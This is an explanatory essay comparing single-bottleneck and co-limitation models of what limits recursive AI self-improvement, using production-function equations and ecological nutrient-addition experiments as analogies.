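# Single bottleneck or co-limitation: two models of what limits recursive AI improvement

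## Recursive AI improvement and the question of what limits it

Recursive AI improvement is the process in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design machines better than itself, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. For decades there was no data to support the argument, but now there is some. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress on well-defined tasks is roughly twice as fast as before.

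Whether AI research can keep accelerating depends on what limits it. In the single-bottleneck model, the scarcest input sets the pace of research. In the co-limitation model, two or more inputs limit research at the same time, so adding more of any of them speeds it up. Ecologists have debated for decades which of these models applies to plants, algae and lakes, and they have had many more opportunities than AI researchers to test them experimentally.

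### The feedback loop

Better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models do more of the research that finds better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this the core feedback loop.

"Algorithms" here means the know-how that goes into a model: the design of the neural network, the training procedure and much of the craft of preparing training data. Economists of AI track this know-how as algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training compute (the computing power used in training) a developer needs to reach a given capability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700.

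Suppose a team finds a training method that does the same job with half the computing power. The company uses it to train its next model on the same number of chips and gets a more capable model. Its researchers then use that model to write experiment code, watch training runs and track down bugs, so the team reaches its next improvement sooner. Much of this already happens. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

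Algorithms are therefore both a product of the loop and an input to it. They feed back through capability, as described above, and also directly, because past discoveries can make the next one easier, by giving researchers better tools and concepts, or harder, by using up the easy ideas. Cunningham and colleagues review economic studies which found that, in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the loss of easy ideas has outweighed the gain in tools and concepts, so steady progress has taken ever more research effort.

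### The inputs

Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs, besides the algorithms themselves, that could run short.

| Input | What it does in the loop | What a shortage would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour | Chooses problems, designs and codes experiments, interprets results; people and AI systems both supply it | AI systems handle part of the work and the rest waits for people |
| Experiment compute | Tests research ideas | Ideas queue for chips |
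| Inference compute | Runs the AI systems that do research | A capable AI researcher exists, but the company can run too few copies |
| Training compute | Trains the final model | Better algorithms exist, but the training run is too small to exploit them |
| Data | Gives the model material to learn from, including practice tasks | Capability stalls even with good algorithms and enough chips |
| Algorithms | Determine how much capability a given training run yields, and how hard the next improvement is | Each improvement takes more work than the last |

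These inputs overlap. Experiments, inference and training can all use the same chips, so a company that runs more AI researchers may have less compute left for their experiments. The research labour of AI systems also depends on both inference compute, which determines how many copies can work, and capability, which determines how good each copy is.

### Two fields

If a wheat field's soil has plenty of phosphorus but very little nitrogen, adding nitrogen raises the yield and adding phosphorus does nothing. Adding both does no better than adding nitrogen alone, at least until nitrogen becomes so plentiful that phosphorus is the scarcer of the two. This is an example of the law of the minimum, which says that the input scarcest relative to need sets growth. Carl Sprengel proposed the law as a guide to fertiliser use as early as 1826, and Justus von Liebig later made it popular (Tang and Riley,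 2021, *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum*).

In the second field, nitrogen and phosphorus limit the crop at the same time, so adding either one alone raises the yield somewhat, and adding both raises it more.

An AI company could resemble either field. If experiment compute is its only bottleneck, ten times as many AI researchers would produce ten times as many ideas, but the company couldn't test them any faster without more chips, so progress would continue at its old pace. In a co-limited company, extra researchers would still help, perhaps by designing more informative experiments, and so would extra chips.

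The bottleneck in the first field can move, and this is easily mistaken for co-limitation. Once the farmer fixes the nitrogen shortage, phosphorus becomes the limit. OpenAI expects something similar in its own research. It predicts that as automation proceeds, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, while compute, "another gating factor", may matter more as other constraints ease. Even if this forecast proves correct, a succession of different bottlenecks over several years would fit the single-bottleneck model, because co-limitation requires two inputs to limit progress in the same period.

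### The basic terms

An input is *limiting* if increasing it, with all the others held fixed, raises growth or output. Nitrogen is the only limiting input in the first field, while both nitrogen and phosphorus are limiting in the second.

*Elasticity* measures how much an input limits an output. It is the percentage change in the output when that input rises by one per cent and the other inputs stay fixed. If one per cent more nitrogen raises the yield by half a per cent, the elasticity of yield with respect to nitrogen is 0.5. In the first field, the elasticity with respect to phosphorus is zero.

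Two inputs are *complements* when a lot of one cannot easily make up for a lack of the other. Nitrogen and phosphorus are complements because a plant needs both to build its DNA. Inputs are *substitutes* when one can readily replace the other, as with two brands of nitrogen fertiliser. It is still disputed whether labour and compute are complements or substitutes in AI research. A careful researcher can sometimes work out what an experiment would show without using compute to run it, which makes labour look like a substitute. But many ideas that seem promising fail in training, and reasoning cannot replace the test. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero under the law of the minimum.

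Two inputs can co-limit a crop or a research programme even if they are complements rather than substitutes, so long as neither is so scarce that it alone determines the outcome.

### Three questions that people often run together

An input limits AI progress today if a company would move faster with somewhat more of it. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. If that is right, research labour has been a limiting input at Anthropic, because a company whose only constraint was experiment compute would have gained nothing from extra labour. The finding does not show whether more chips would also have helped, and the public evidence for it is thin. The estimated speed-up ranges from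 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, it drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out in stages the size of the labour increase behind a doubled pace. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.

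1. Capability grows through algorithms and training compute together. If training compute keeps to its old growth rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra speed, so they must improve more than twice as fast. (If the two had contributed equally before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast.) Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
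2. Labour is only one input to better algorithms, because ideas need testing. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, which gives each an elasticity of one half. A given speed-up in algorithms then takes the square of that speed-up in labour, or roughly four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up easy ideas faster, so the labour needed to sustain the new pace keeps growing. Cotra's rough guess for the present is a tenfold speed-up.

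Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold, which is close. But the second step assumes co-limitation, so the calculation is not evidence for it. It does illustrate how much of a gain in one input can be lost before the final output. Gains on cruder measures can shrink in the same way. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

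A system can be co-limited for small changes and have a single bottleneck for large ones, so evidence about today does not settle what would limit progress if research labour grew a thousandfold. No company could hire that many researchers, but copies of an AI researcher might supply the labour. In the second field, adding nitrogen helps now, but a thousand times as much would not produce anything like a thousandfold harvest, because phosphorus would soon be the only thing limiting the crop. The outcome for AI research depends on how far labour can replace compute. Extra labour would keep helping if good judgement could replace most experiments, but it would stop helping if every idea needed a test that uses a lot of compute. In Lorica's summary, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That gives little reason to expect a natural brake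 in 2027, but it is weak evidence about a thousandfold increase. If Cotra is right that labour has sped up tenfold so far, reaching a thousandfold would take a further factor of a hundred, which nobody has yet observed.

Whether growth then speeds up or fades depends on the strength of the loop as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues hold outside inputs, such as people and chips, fixed and ask how much the flow of new improvements rises when the stock of algorithmic know-how grows by one per cent. If the flow also rises by exactly one per cent, progress continues at a constant percentage rate. If it rises by more, progress keeps accelerating on its own. If it rises by less, growth gradually fades.

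A bottleneck can weaken the loop, but the loop can also fade even without one, because ideas get harder to find. This is the gap in Good's argument, since machines that do all of the research are not enough for an explosion if each discovery takes much more effort than the one before. AI systems might also rapidly improve one part of the training process until the parts they cannot improve account for nearly all the cost. This would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, a real acceleration that later stalls.

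Their own rough estimate, from September 2026, is that the loop was not yet strong enough. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and calculated that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold speed-up from AI over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, or about 9% a point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but the return per point seems to be rising, and the estimate depends on several quantities that nobody outside the companies can measure well. METR's later finding that the pace had doubled does not contradict the estimate, because progress can double with the help of growing outside inputs even if the loop is too weak to keep accelerating without them.

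Much public disagreement comes from switching between these questions without saying so. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is making AI research much easier but denies that a fast takeoff follows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that naively extrapolating the METR findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Both agree that AI is speeding up AI research, but they disagree about whether the gains compound, and a better measurement of the current speed-up would not by itself resolve that disagreement.

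Which model is right matters for policy and for takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI capability rises once AI does most AI research. If experiment compute alone limits progress, a large increase in AI research labour speeds it up briefly at most, and governments that control chips can set the pace. If several inputs limit progress together, it can accelerate further on a fixed stock of chips, and restricting one input slows progress but may not stop it.

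### What ecology can lend to the question

The most useful thing ecologists have is the factorial addition experiment. The researcher leaves one plot alone, adds nitrogen to another, phosphorus to a third and both to a fourth, then compares the growth. Cunningham and colleagues suggest nearly the same experiment for AI companies, which could give teams randomised amounts of labour and experiment compute. That would be expensive, and it would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

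Ecologists have also made errors. Critics have questioned the law of the minimum since the 1820s, yet modellers have built it into simulations of crops, oceans and the global carbon cycle. When Tang and Riley compared it with two rival formulas, it did about as well on algae but much worse on marsh plants, which turned out to be limited by nitrogen and phosphorus together. The algae measurements varied too little to tell the formulas apart. Records from AI companies have a related weakness. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that staff numbers and chips have both roughly tripled each year, which makes it very hard to tell which of the two was limiting progress.

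The numbers from fertiliser trials don't carry over to AI research. A plant's chemistry determines its need for phosphorus, and its cells cannot do without the element. Nothing comparable fixes the number of chips an AI researcher needs, which could change within months if someone found a better way to predict large training runs from small ones. AI research also produces the algorithms, and increasingly the labour, that go into the next round, whereas a crop does not make its own phosphorus. Fertiliser trials can therefore show how to find out which inputs limit growth, but they are much less help in predicting whether AI progress will speed up or fade.

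## Stating the two models as equations

The two wheat fields respond differently to nitrogen because their yields depend on nutrients in different ways, which can be written as different equations. Similar equations can describe an AI research team whose output, Y, is the number of ideas it tests in a week. Let A be the number it could test with its research labour if experiment compute were unlimited, and let B be the number it could test with its experiment compute if labour were unlimited.

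### From the minimum rule to multiplication

The law of the minimum is

Y = min(A, B)

With A = 10 and B = 30, the team tests 10 ideas a week, and more compute would not raise that number. A and B count the tests each resource allows, so the smaller one belongs to the resource that is "scarcest relative to need". If each test takes 50 chip-days, B is the number of chip-days in the week divided by 50. Taking the smaller of A and B gives what economists call the Leontief production function, and some biologists use a version of it. *Inhibition of bacterial growth by antibiotics* (2025), for example, models a product that takes a fixed number of units of each resource, so the cell can make it only as fast as the resource with the fewest complete sets allows.

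The minimum rule suits a team with a backlog, where ideas wait in a queue and the chips never stand idle. Other teams have to see one result before they can think of the next experiment. If labour and compute strictly take turns, the time spent on each idea is the sum of the two steps:

1/Y = 1/A + 1/B

This is the additive form. With A = B = 10, each idea takes a tenth of a week of labour and then a tenth of a week of computing, so the team tests 5 ideas a week. The minimum rule would give 10. Shortening either step raises the rate, so both inputs are limiting.

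The synthesizing unit, which ecologists take from work by Kooijman in 1998, lies between the two:

1/Y = 1/A + 1/B − 1/(A + B)

Here the system waits for both inputs at once, and each arrives at random. The average wait is the sum of the two separate average waits minus their average overlap, which is the last term. With A = B = 10, the system produces about 6.7 ideas a week.

In all three forms Y can never exceed A or B. The multiplicative form that economists use, called Cobb–Douglas, has no such ceiling:

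Y = A^α · B^(1 − α)

A and B are now the amounts of the two inputs. Their elasticities are α and 1 − α, whatever the ratio of A to B. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this form for research in general, with an exponent of 0.7 on cognitive labour and 0.3 on physical labour and capital together. The 0.7 is labour's approximate share of research and development spending, which should match its elasticity if organisations spend their budgets efficiently. Each tenfold increase in cognitive labour then multiplies research effort by about five, even with no additional laboratories or machines. The spending share supports this estimate only for the first few per cent of such an increase. Beyond that, the estimate depends on the equation's assumption that the elasticities stay constant.

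### The CES family

Most of these forms belong to one family, the CES functions, in which the elasticity of substitution σ is constant:

Y = (s·A^ρ + (1 − s)·B^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight s lies between 0 and 1. The formula entered economics in a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow, according to *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (Biddle, 2020). Ecologists also use formulas of this type. The *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) use one to describe growth on essential nutrients, and *Are microbes colimited by multiple resources?* (Held and Manhart, 2024) uses one for the total growth that a supply of nutrients can support.

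When ρ is a large negative number, the smaller input dominates the sum. With A = 10, B = 20 and ρ = −10, the term A^ρ is 1,024 times as large as B^ρ. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ goes to 0 and the formula becomes the minimum rule. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas with α = s. Positive values of ρ, up to 1, make the inputs substitutes.

The additive form is the case ρ = −1, apart from a constant factor. Setting s = ½ gives

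Y = (½·A^(−1) + ½·B^(−1))^(−1) = 2/(1/A + 1/B)

which is exactly twice the additive result. Doubling the scale changes no percentages, so the two have the same elasticities, and both have σ = 0.5. The synthesizing unit is not quite a CES function, but for inputs near balance or far from it, it behaves like one with ρ between about −1.7 and −2.

Models of AI research differ in what their formulas combine. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute with cognitive labour, and leave open whether the two are complements or substitutes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines research tasks instead, with σ between 0 and 1, so extra work on one task only partly makes up for neglect of another. AI systems could replace people easily within a task even if the tasks were strong complements. A value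 of σ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the formula combines.

The equations above also assume that more of one input doesn't change the supply of the other. *Some thoughts on the concept of colimitation* (Saito, Goepfert and Ritt, 2008) distinguishes three mathematical types of co-limitation, one of which covers nutrients that depend on each other, as when a cell needs zinc to use a source of phosphorus. Compute and research labour are partly dependent in this way, because AI researchers run on chips. If a company buys more chips and uses some of them to run more AI researchers, A and B both rise.

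### One equation, two states

Now take the additive form with A = B = 10, so the team tests 5 ideas a week. The elasticity of output with respect to compute is

A/(A + B) = 10/20 = 0.5

and the elasticity with respect to labour, B/(A + B), is also 0.5. Doubling either input raises output by a third, to 6.7 ideas. The team is co-limited.

Then AI systems multiply the team's research labour by ten, while its compute stays the same. Output rises by 82%, to 9.1 ideas a week. The elasticity with respect to compute is now 100/110, or 0.91, and the elasticity with respect to labour has fallen to 0.09. Doubling the labour again would add only 5% to output, while doubling the compute would add 83%. Although the equation is the same, compute is now the team's single bottleneck for most practical purposes.

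How quickly this happens depends on σ. In a CES function with equal weights, the elasticity of output with respect to the scarcer input, divided by the elasticity with respect to the more plentiful one, equals (plentiful/scarce)^(−ρ). In the table, each form starts from balance, and A is then multiplied by ten.

| Form | σ | Rise in output | Elasticity with respect to B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
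| Minimum rule | 0 | none | 1 |
| Synthesizing unit | varies, 0.33 to 0.38 | 49% | 0.98 |
| Additive, or CES with ρ = −1 | 0.5 | 82% | 0.91 |
| CES with ρ = −0.25 | 0.8 | 169% | 0.64 |
| Cobb–Douglas with equal exponents | 1 | 216% | 0.5 |

With ρ = −0.25, one input would have to be 10,000 times as plentiful as the other before the scarcer one's elasticity reached 0.91. Economists have tried to estimate σ for compute and research labour, and their estimates matter because σ helps determine whether one input or both limit progress.

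For any σ between 0 and 1, the same system is co-limited when its inputs are near balance and has something close to a single bottleneck when they are far from it. The two models are therefore incompatible only in their pure forms. Under the strict minimum rule, only one input limits the system at a time, except at exact balance, where the system needs more of both to grow. Under Cobb–Douglas, neither input ever becomes the sole bottleneck.

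In microbiology, Held, Krishna and colleagues (2024) similarly treat limitation as a continuum along which a population moves as its nutrient supply changes, in *Nutrient colimitation is a quantitative, dynamic property of microbial populations*. They found co-limitation in genetically identical populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* under common laboratory conditions, with the speed of growth and the final amount of growth co-limited to different degrees. What limits a system can therefore depend on which output one measures.

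Another theory softens Liebig's rule, the law of the minimum. Textbooks often picture this law as a barrel with staves of unequal length, which holds water only up to the shortest. *Global Constraint Principle for Microbial Growth Law* (2024) gives the barrel terraced staves that spread outwards in steps. Each step represents another constraint on how the cell divides its internal resources, and above it the same amount of water raises the level less. Returns to a nutrient therefore diminish in stages instead of stopping abruptly, as they do under the original rule.

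The choice of equation affects existing estimates of AI's contribution to research. Cotra calculates that doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes about four times the labour, assuming that the elasticity of labour stays at one half, as it does under Cobb–Douglas. With ρ = −1, a balanced start and a fixed stock of compute, no amount of extra labour would quite double the pace. The two equations give almost the same answer for a one per cent increase in labour.

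### What the forms look like against real organisms

Tang and Riley asked which of the forms follows from chemistry. They treat a growing organism as if it were a single enzyme that has to bind two nutrients before it can release a unit of biomass. To this they apply the law of mass action, under which the rate of a reaction is proportional to the concentrations of the substances that react. The full equations are awkward, and successive simplifications lead to the forms above:

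1. Suppose that a nutrient, once bound, hardly ever comes loose before the enzyme uses it. The result is the synthesizing unit.
2. Suppose also that the nutrients bind in a fixed order. This removes one of the two routes to the product and gives the additive form.
3. Work out growth as if the second nutrient were unlimited, then as if the first were, and keep the smaller number. This is the minimum rule.

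All three versions also contain a term for the enzyme's top speed when both nutrients are plentiful. Research may have a similar limit if some experiments take a certain amount of time no matter how many chips and people are available.

This is why Tang and Riley call the minimum rule a crude approximation. Its error is largest when the two nutrients are about equally scarce, because treating one of them as unlimited is least reasonable then. The argument assumes that rules for a single enzyme scale up to a whole plant. Tang and Riley support this assumption mainly by citing successful models of microbes, so the fit to data matters more than the derivation.

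They fitted the three forms to eight data sets. Two came from a 1974 study of a single-celled alga grown on phosphorus and vitamin B12. The other six came from a 1984 experiment on three marsh plants (a sedge, a grass and a cattail), grown in pots with different amounts of nitrogen and phosphorus and harvested after five and seven months. The synthesizing unit fitted both groups best, but its fit was only slightly better than the minimum rule's on the alga and the additive form's on the plants. The minimum rule failed on the plants, most badly on the second harvest of cattail.

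The fitted constants are more worrying than the poor fits. Each form has a constant for how much of a nutrient the organism needs to reach half its top speed when the other nutrient is unlimited. For the second cattail harvest, the minimum rule put this constant about 45 times lower than the synthesizing unit did, for both nitrogen and phosphorus. Someone who trusted those numbers would conclude that the plants approach full growth on a tiny supply of either. Even on the fast-adapted algae, where the minimum rule fitted well, its constants were more than four times those of the synthesizing unit. A wrong equation can match the data it was tuned on and still mislead about conditions outside them. (Tang and Riley had no direct measurement of the true constants, so this comparison assumes that the synthesizing unit is the more accurate form.)

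An experiment on another alga narrowly favoured multiplication over the minimum rule. Spijkerman, de Castro and Gaedke (2011), in *Independent Colimitation for Carbon Dioxide and Inorganic Phosphorus*, grew *Chlamydomonas acidophila* with scarce phosphorus and either high or low carbon dioxide. Unlike in Cobb–Douglas, growth levels off in their multiplicative model, because it multiplies two fractions, one for each nutrient, that rise towards 1 as the nutrient becomes plentiful. On a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, this model scored −250 and the minimum rule scored −245.

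That margin is modest, and Spijkerman and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the data behind it. The nutrient concentrations were too low to measure, so they calculated them, partly from the growth rates that the models then had to explain. In a separate enrichment experiment, adding phosphorus alone raised growth 3.8-fold and adding phosphorus and carbon dioxide together raised it 4.8-fold, while adding carbon dioxide alone did not help. They count this against the minimum rule, but a bottleneck that moved from phosphorus to carbon dioxide could produce the same pattern. They also point out that the minimum rule fitted fairly well because phosphorus was much the stronger limit. In their best equation, the elasticity of growth with respect to carbon dioxide works out at only about 0.1 in the high-carbon-dioxide cultures. The rival equations give nearly the same predictions when one nutrient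 limits growth much more than the other.

*Non-Redfield, nutrient synergy and flexible internal elemental stoichiometry in a marine bacterium* (Trautwein, Feenders and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger data set, from about 1,300 cultures of *Phaeobacter inhibens* grown on 415 combinations of ammonium, which supplies nitrogen, and phosphate. The minimum rule matched growth only where ammonium was scarce, below about 1 millimole per litre. Above that, the bacteria mostly grew more than the rule predicted, which Trautwein and colleagues attribute to co-limitation.

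Some of that excess probably comes from the method. The predicted growth for each combination was the smaller of two medians, one taken at that ammonium level across all phosphate levels and the other at that phosphate level across all ammonium levels. Each median includes cultures that were short of the other nutrient, so it understates the growth that a rich supply of both can support. Even a bacterium that followed the minimum rule exactly would grow more than predicted in the richest cultures. The match at low ammonium is more reliable evidence, but it can't show which equation is right, because every form with a σ well below 1 comes close to the minimum rule when one nutrient is very scarce.

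Held and Manhart reach much the same conclusion from the wider literature on microbes. The few good measurements of growth rates generally count against the strict minimum rule, but they are too noisy to distinguish between the various forms of co-limitation, whose curves are very similar. The ecological evidence therefore gives good reason to doubt that σ = 0, but it helps little in choosing among positive values of σ.

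### Liebig's law in an AI calculator

A teaching calculator on a Stanford course website explicitly applies Liebig's law to AI. The user sets yearly growth rates for four parts of the compute supply. The defaults are 45% for chip production, 28% for memory bandwidth (how fast chips can move data in and out of memory), 15% for energy capacity and 35% for the networks that connect chips. The calculator takes the lowest of the four rates, so with the defaults it shows energy as the current bottleneck and usable compute growing by 15% a year.

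But the law of the minimum compares amounts, and the calculator compares growth rates. Suppose the world has enough chips for 100 units of compute and enough power for 200. Chips are the bottleneck even though they are growing faster, so usable compute grows at their rate of 45%. After a year there are chips for 145 units and power for 230. Power becomes the bottleneck after about three years, when both can support roughly 304 units, and growth then drops to power's rate of 15%. If the rates never change, the slowest-growing input eventually becomes the scarcest, but how long that takes depends on the starting amounts.

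The course page contains a counterexample to its own formula. It attributes the very high profit margins of the chip designer Nvidia to chips having been the bottleneck, yet chips grow fastest of the four in its default settings. It also suggests raising chip growth above 80% to see the bottleneck shift to energy, but with the other defaults in place, the calculator already shows energy as the bottleneck.

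The four rates are also in different units. The chip figure is the total computing power that all manufacturers produce in a year, while the memory figure is the improvement from one generation of chip to the next. Total memory bandwidth also grows with the number of chips, so 28% is too low to compare with 45%. The energy figure measures power, and a given amount of power supports more computing as chips become more efficient. The page does call the calculator a "pedagogical toy", and it lists as a limitation that several factors can partly constrain a real system at once.

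A better calculator would convert each input into the amount of compute it can support and then weight the growth rates by elasticity. For small changes,

growth of Y = (elasticity of A × growth of A) + (elasticity of B × growth of B)

Under the minimum rule, the scarcer input has an elasticity of 1 and the other has 0, so in the example with 100 units of chips and 200 of power, usable compute grows by 45% in the first year. Under the additive form, the elasticities are two thirds for chips and one third for power, and usable compute grows by roughly a third. The minimum rule gives 15% growth only when power is scarcer than chips, and the additive form comes close to 15% only when power is far scarcer.

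## Testing for limitation by adding inputs singly and together

Two equations can fit the same growth measurements almost equally well yet predict different results from adding only one input. The factorial addition experiment tests these predictions by comparing four arms: neither input added, A alone, B alone, and both.

### Running the experiment

A field trial with two nutrients goes roughly as follows.

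1. The researcher marks out plots that are as alike as possible and assigns them at random to the four arms, with several plots (replicates) in each.
2. Each nutrient goes on at a dose that should end any shortage without poisoning the plants. In the grassland trials that Fay, Gherardi and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Interactions among nutrients govern the global grassland biomass–precipitation relationship*, the dose was 10 grams of each nutrient per square metre per year, which is more than the researchers expected the plants to need.
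3. After one or more growing seasons, the researcher harvests, dries and weighs the plants. For algae, chlorophyll often stands in for weight.
4. Dividing the average of each treated arm by the average of the untreated arm gives three response ratios: R_A, R_B and R_AB. A ratio of 1.4 means 40% more growth.
5. The researcher decides which ratios are large enough to count as responses, and checks whether the gain from both nutrients exceeds the two separate gains added together.

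For the last step, Harpole, Ngai and colleagues (2011), in *Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities*, use an interaction index:

interaction = (R_AB + 1) − (R_A + R_B)

The index is zero when the gain from both nutrients equals the sum of the separate gains. Ecologists call a clearly positive value synergy.

An experiment with fewer arms leaves open whether growth has a single bottleneck or is co-limited. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Global meta-analysis shows pervasive phosphorus limitation of aboveground plant production*, compiled 652 field experiments that added phosphorus. Aboveground plant growth rose significantly in 46.2% of them, and the average rise was 34.9%. Phosphorus evidently limits plants in many places, but a plot that gains from phosphorus might also gain from nitrogen, and a plot that doesn't might respond to phosphorus once it has more nitrogen. Testing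 these possibilities also requires plots that receive nitrogen alone and plots that receive both nutrients.

### Four patterns of limitation

In *single limitation*, only one input raises growth, and adding both raises it no more than adding that one alone. In *serial limitation*, one input raises growth by itself, and the other helps only once the first has been added. *Alleviation of Nutrient Co-limitation Increases Grassland Biomass Production, But Not Carbon Storage* describes a case of serial limitation from a 13-year experiment, in which nitrogen alone increased plant biomass and nitrogen with phosphorus increased it more.

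Harpole and colleagues use "co-limitation" only for two patterns. In *simultaneous co-limitation*, adding either input alone has no effect, but adding both raises growth. In *independent co-limitation*, adding either input alone raises growth.

Other ecologists use the terms differently, which makes published counts hard to compare. The 13-year grassland study calls its serial result "serial co-limitation". *Global analysis of ocean phytoplankton nutrient limitation reveals high prevalence of co-limitation* (Browning and Moore, 2023) calls a result "independent" when growth requires both nutrients, which Harpole and colleagues call "simultaneous". Saito and colleagues use "independent" to describe the separate roles that two nutrients play in the cell, not how growth responds to them.

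Strictly, only independent co-limitation involves two limiting inputs, because only there does each one raise growth while the other stays fixed.

### What each equation predicts

Suppose that output starts at 1 and the experimenter doubles each input.

| Equation | A doubled | B doubled | Both doubled | Interaction | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule, inputs in balance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Simultaneous co-limitation |
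| Minimum rule, B 50% in surplus | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | Serial limitation |
| Additive form, scaled to start at 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2 | 0.33 | Independent co-limitation |
| Multiplicative form, equal exponents | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.17 | Independent co-limitation |

When B is 50% in surplus, A is the bottleneck at first. Doubling A raises output to 1.5, at which point B runs short.

Doubling both inputs doubles the output under every equation, so a larger response to both together than to either alone does not refute the minimum rule. Synergy doesn't refute it either, because synergy is largest under that rule, where adding either input alone raises output the least.

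A response to each input alone refutes the minimum rule, at least for a single uniform system. Under that rule, at most one of the two single additions can work from any given starting point. The system has to be uniform because a field with one half short of nitrogen and the other half short of phosphorus could respond to each nutrient alone, even if every plant in it followed the minimum rule.

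The same reasoning applies to AI research. If a company adds research labour and chips at the same time and its progress jumps, we learn almost nothing about which model is right. We would learn much more by measuring the gain from adding each input alone.

The pattern also depends on how much of each input is added. In the case where B is 50% in surplus, raising each input by 40% instead of doubling it gives 1.4 for A alone, 1 for B alone, and 1.4 for both together. This is the pattern of single limitation, although the system has not changed.

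The result of a four-arm test also depends on its starting point. Clayton, Lemanski and colleagues (2024), in *Two-way NxP fertilisation experiment on barley (Hordeum vulgare)*, grew barley in pots with six levels of nitrogen and six of phosphorus, in all 36 combinations. Neither nutrient had any effect without the other, so a four-arm test that started from the unfertilised pots would find simultaneous co-limitation. Once the phosphorus dose passed 0.25 millimoles, nitrogen raised growth strongly and further phosphorus made little or no difference. A four-arm test that started above that dose, with nitrogen still scarce, would find single limitation by nitrogen.

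Clayton and colleagues describe this as synergy above a critical level of phosphorus. The minimum rule predicts roughly the same result for one species, that adding nitrogen helps only when phosphorus is ample.

### What the large syntheses found

Elser, Bracken and colleagues (2007), in *Global analysis of nitrogen and phosphorus limitation of primary producers*, compiled 1,069 experiments, with 653 in fresh water, 243 in the sea and 173 on land. The average length of an experiment ranged from about a week for drifting algae to about six years for tundra. Nitrogen and phosphorus had equally strong effects, on average, both on land and in fresh water. Nitrogen had the stronger effect in the sea, though phosphorus helped there too. Many ecologists had thought instead that phosphorus limited lakes and that nitrogen limited the land and the sea. In all three settings, adding both nutrients raised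 growth more than adding either one alone.

These averages can't show that any particular lake or field was co-limited. If half the experiments responded only to nitrogen and half only to phosphorus, the average would show a response to both. Elser and colleagues explain the synergy by suggesting that adding one nutrient quickly makes the other scarce, which would happen if the two supplies were usually close to balance. The minimum rule predicts the same thing for a system near balance.

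Harpole and colleagues therefore took the 641 experiments in this collection that had all four arms and classified each separately. They counted a response only if growth differed from the control by at least 38.5%. The last column compares each result with the minimum rule.

| Result | Studies | Share | Compatible with the minimum rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous co-limitation | 114 | 18% | Yes, near balance |
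| Independent co-limitation | 65 | 10% | No, if the system is uniform |
| Serial limitation | 141 | 22% | Yes |
| Single limitation | 95 | 15% | Yes |
| No response | 131 | 20% | Yes, if something else is scarce |
| Some negative response | 95 | 15% | No, since the rule has no place for harm |

Simultaneous and independent co-limitation together make up 28% of the studies, and Harpole and colleagues conclude that the law of the minimum fails in at least one study in four. But the 28% includes simultaneous co-limitation, which can easily occur under that law. If the law holds, a generous dose of the scarcer nutrient raises growth only until the other nutrient runs short. When the other nutrient's surplus is less than 38.5%, the rise is too small to count, so neither nutrient appears to work alone. Harpole and colleagues accept that simultaneous co-limitation could be a special case of the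 law, but argue that it doesn't fit the law as usually stated.

Setting aside the negative results, only the 65 studies that found independent co-limitation, one in ten, directly contradict the rule. Most of these studies were of communities of several species, for which the test is less decisive.

Harpole and colleagues also found synergy in 54% of the studies. Most of it came from serial limitation and simultaneous co-limitation, so this figure isn't evidence against the minimum rule. *Temperature‐dependent responses to light and nutrients in phytoplankton* cites both syntheses for the view that limitation by multiple resources is the rule rather than the exception in communities. That is true of the 415 studies that showed some kind of limitation if serial limitation counts, since 77% of them then showed limitation by multiple resources. The share falls to 43% if it is excluded.

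The negative results are a separate problem. In 59 of those 95 studies, adding one nutrient alone reduced growth, and adding the other as well reversed the loss. Harpole and colleagues think nutritional imbalance is a more likely cause than poisoning.

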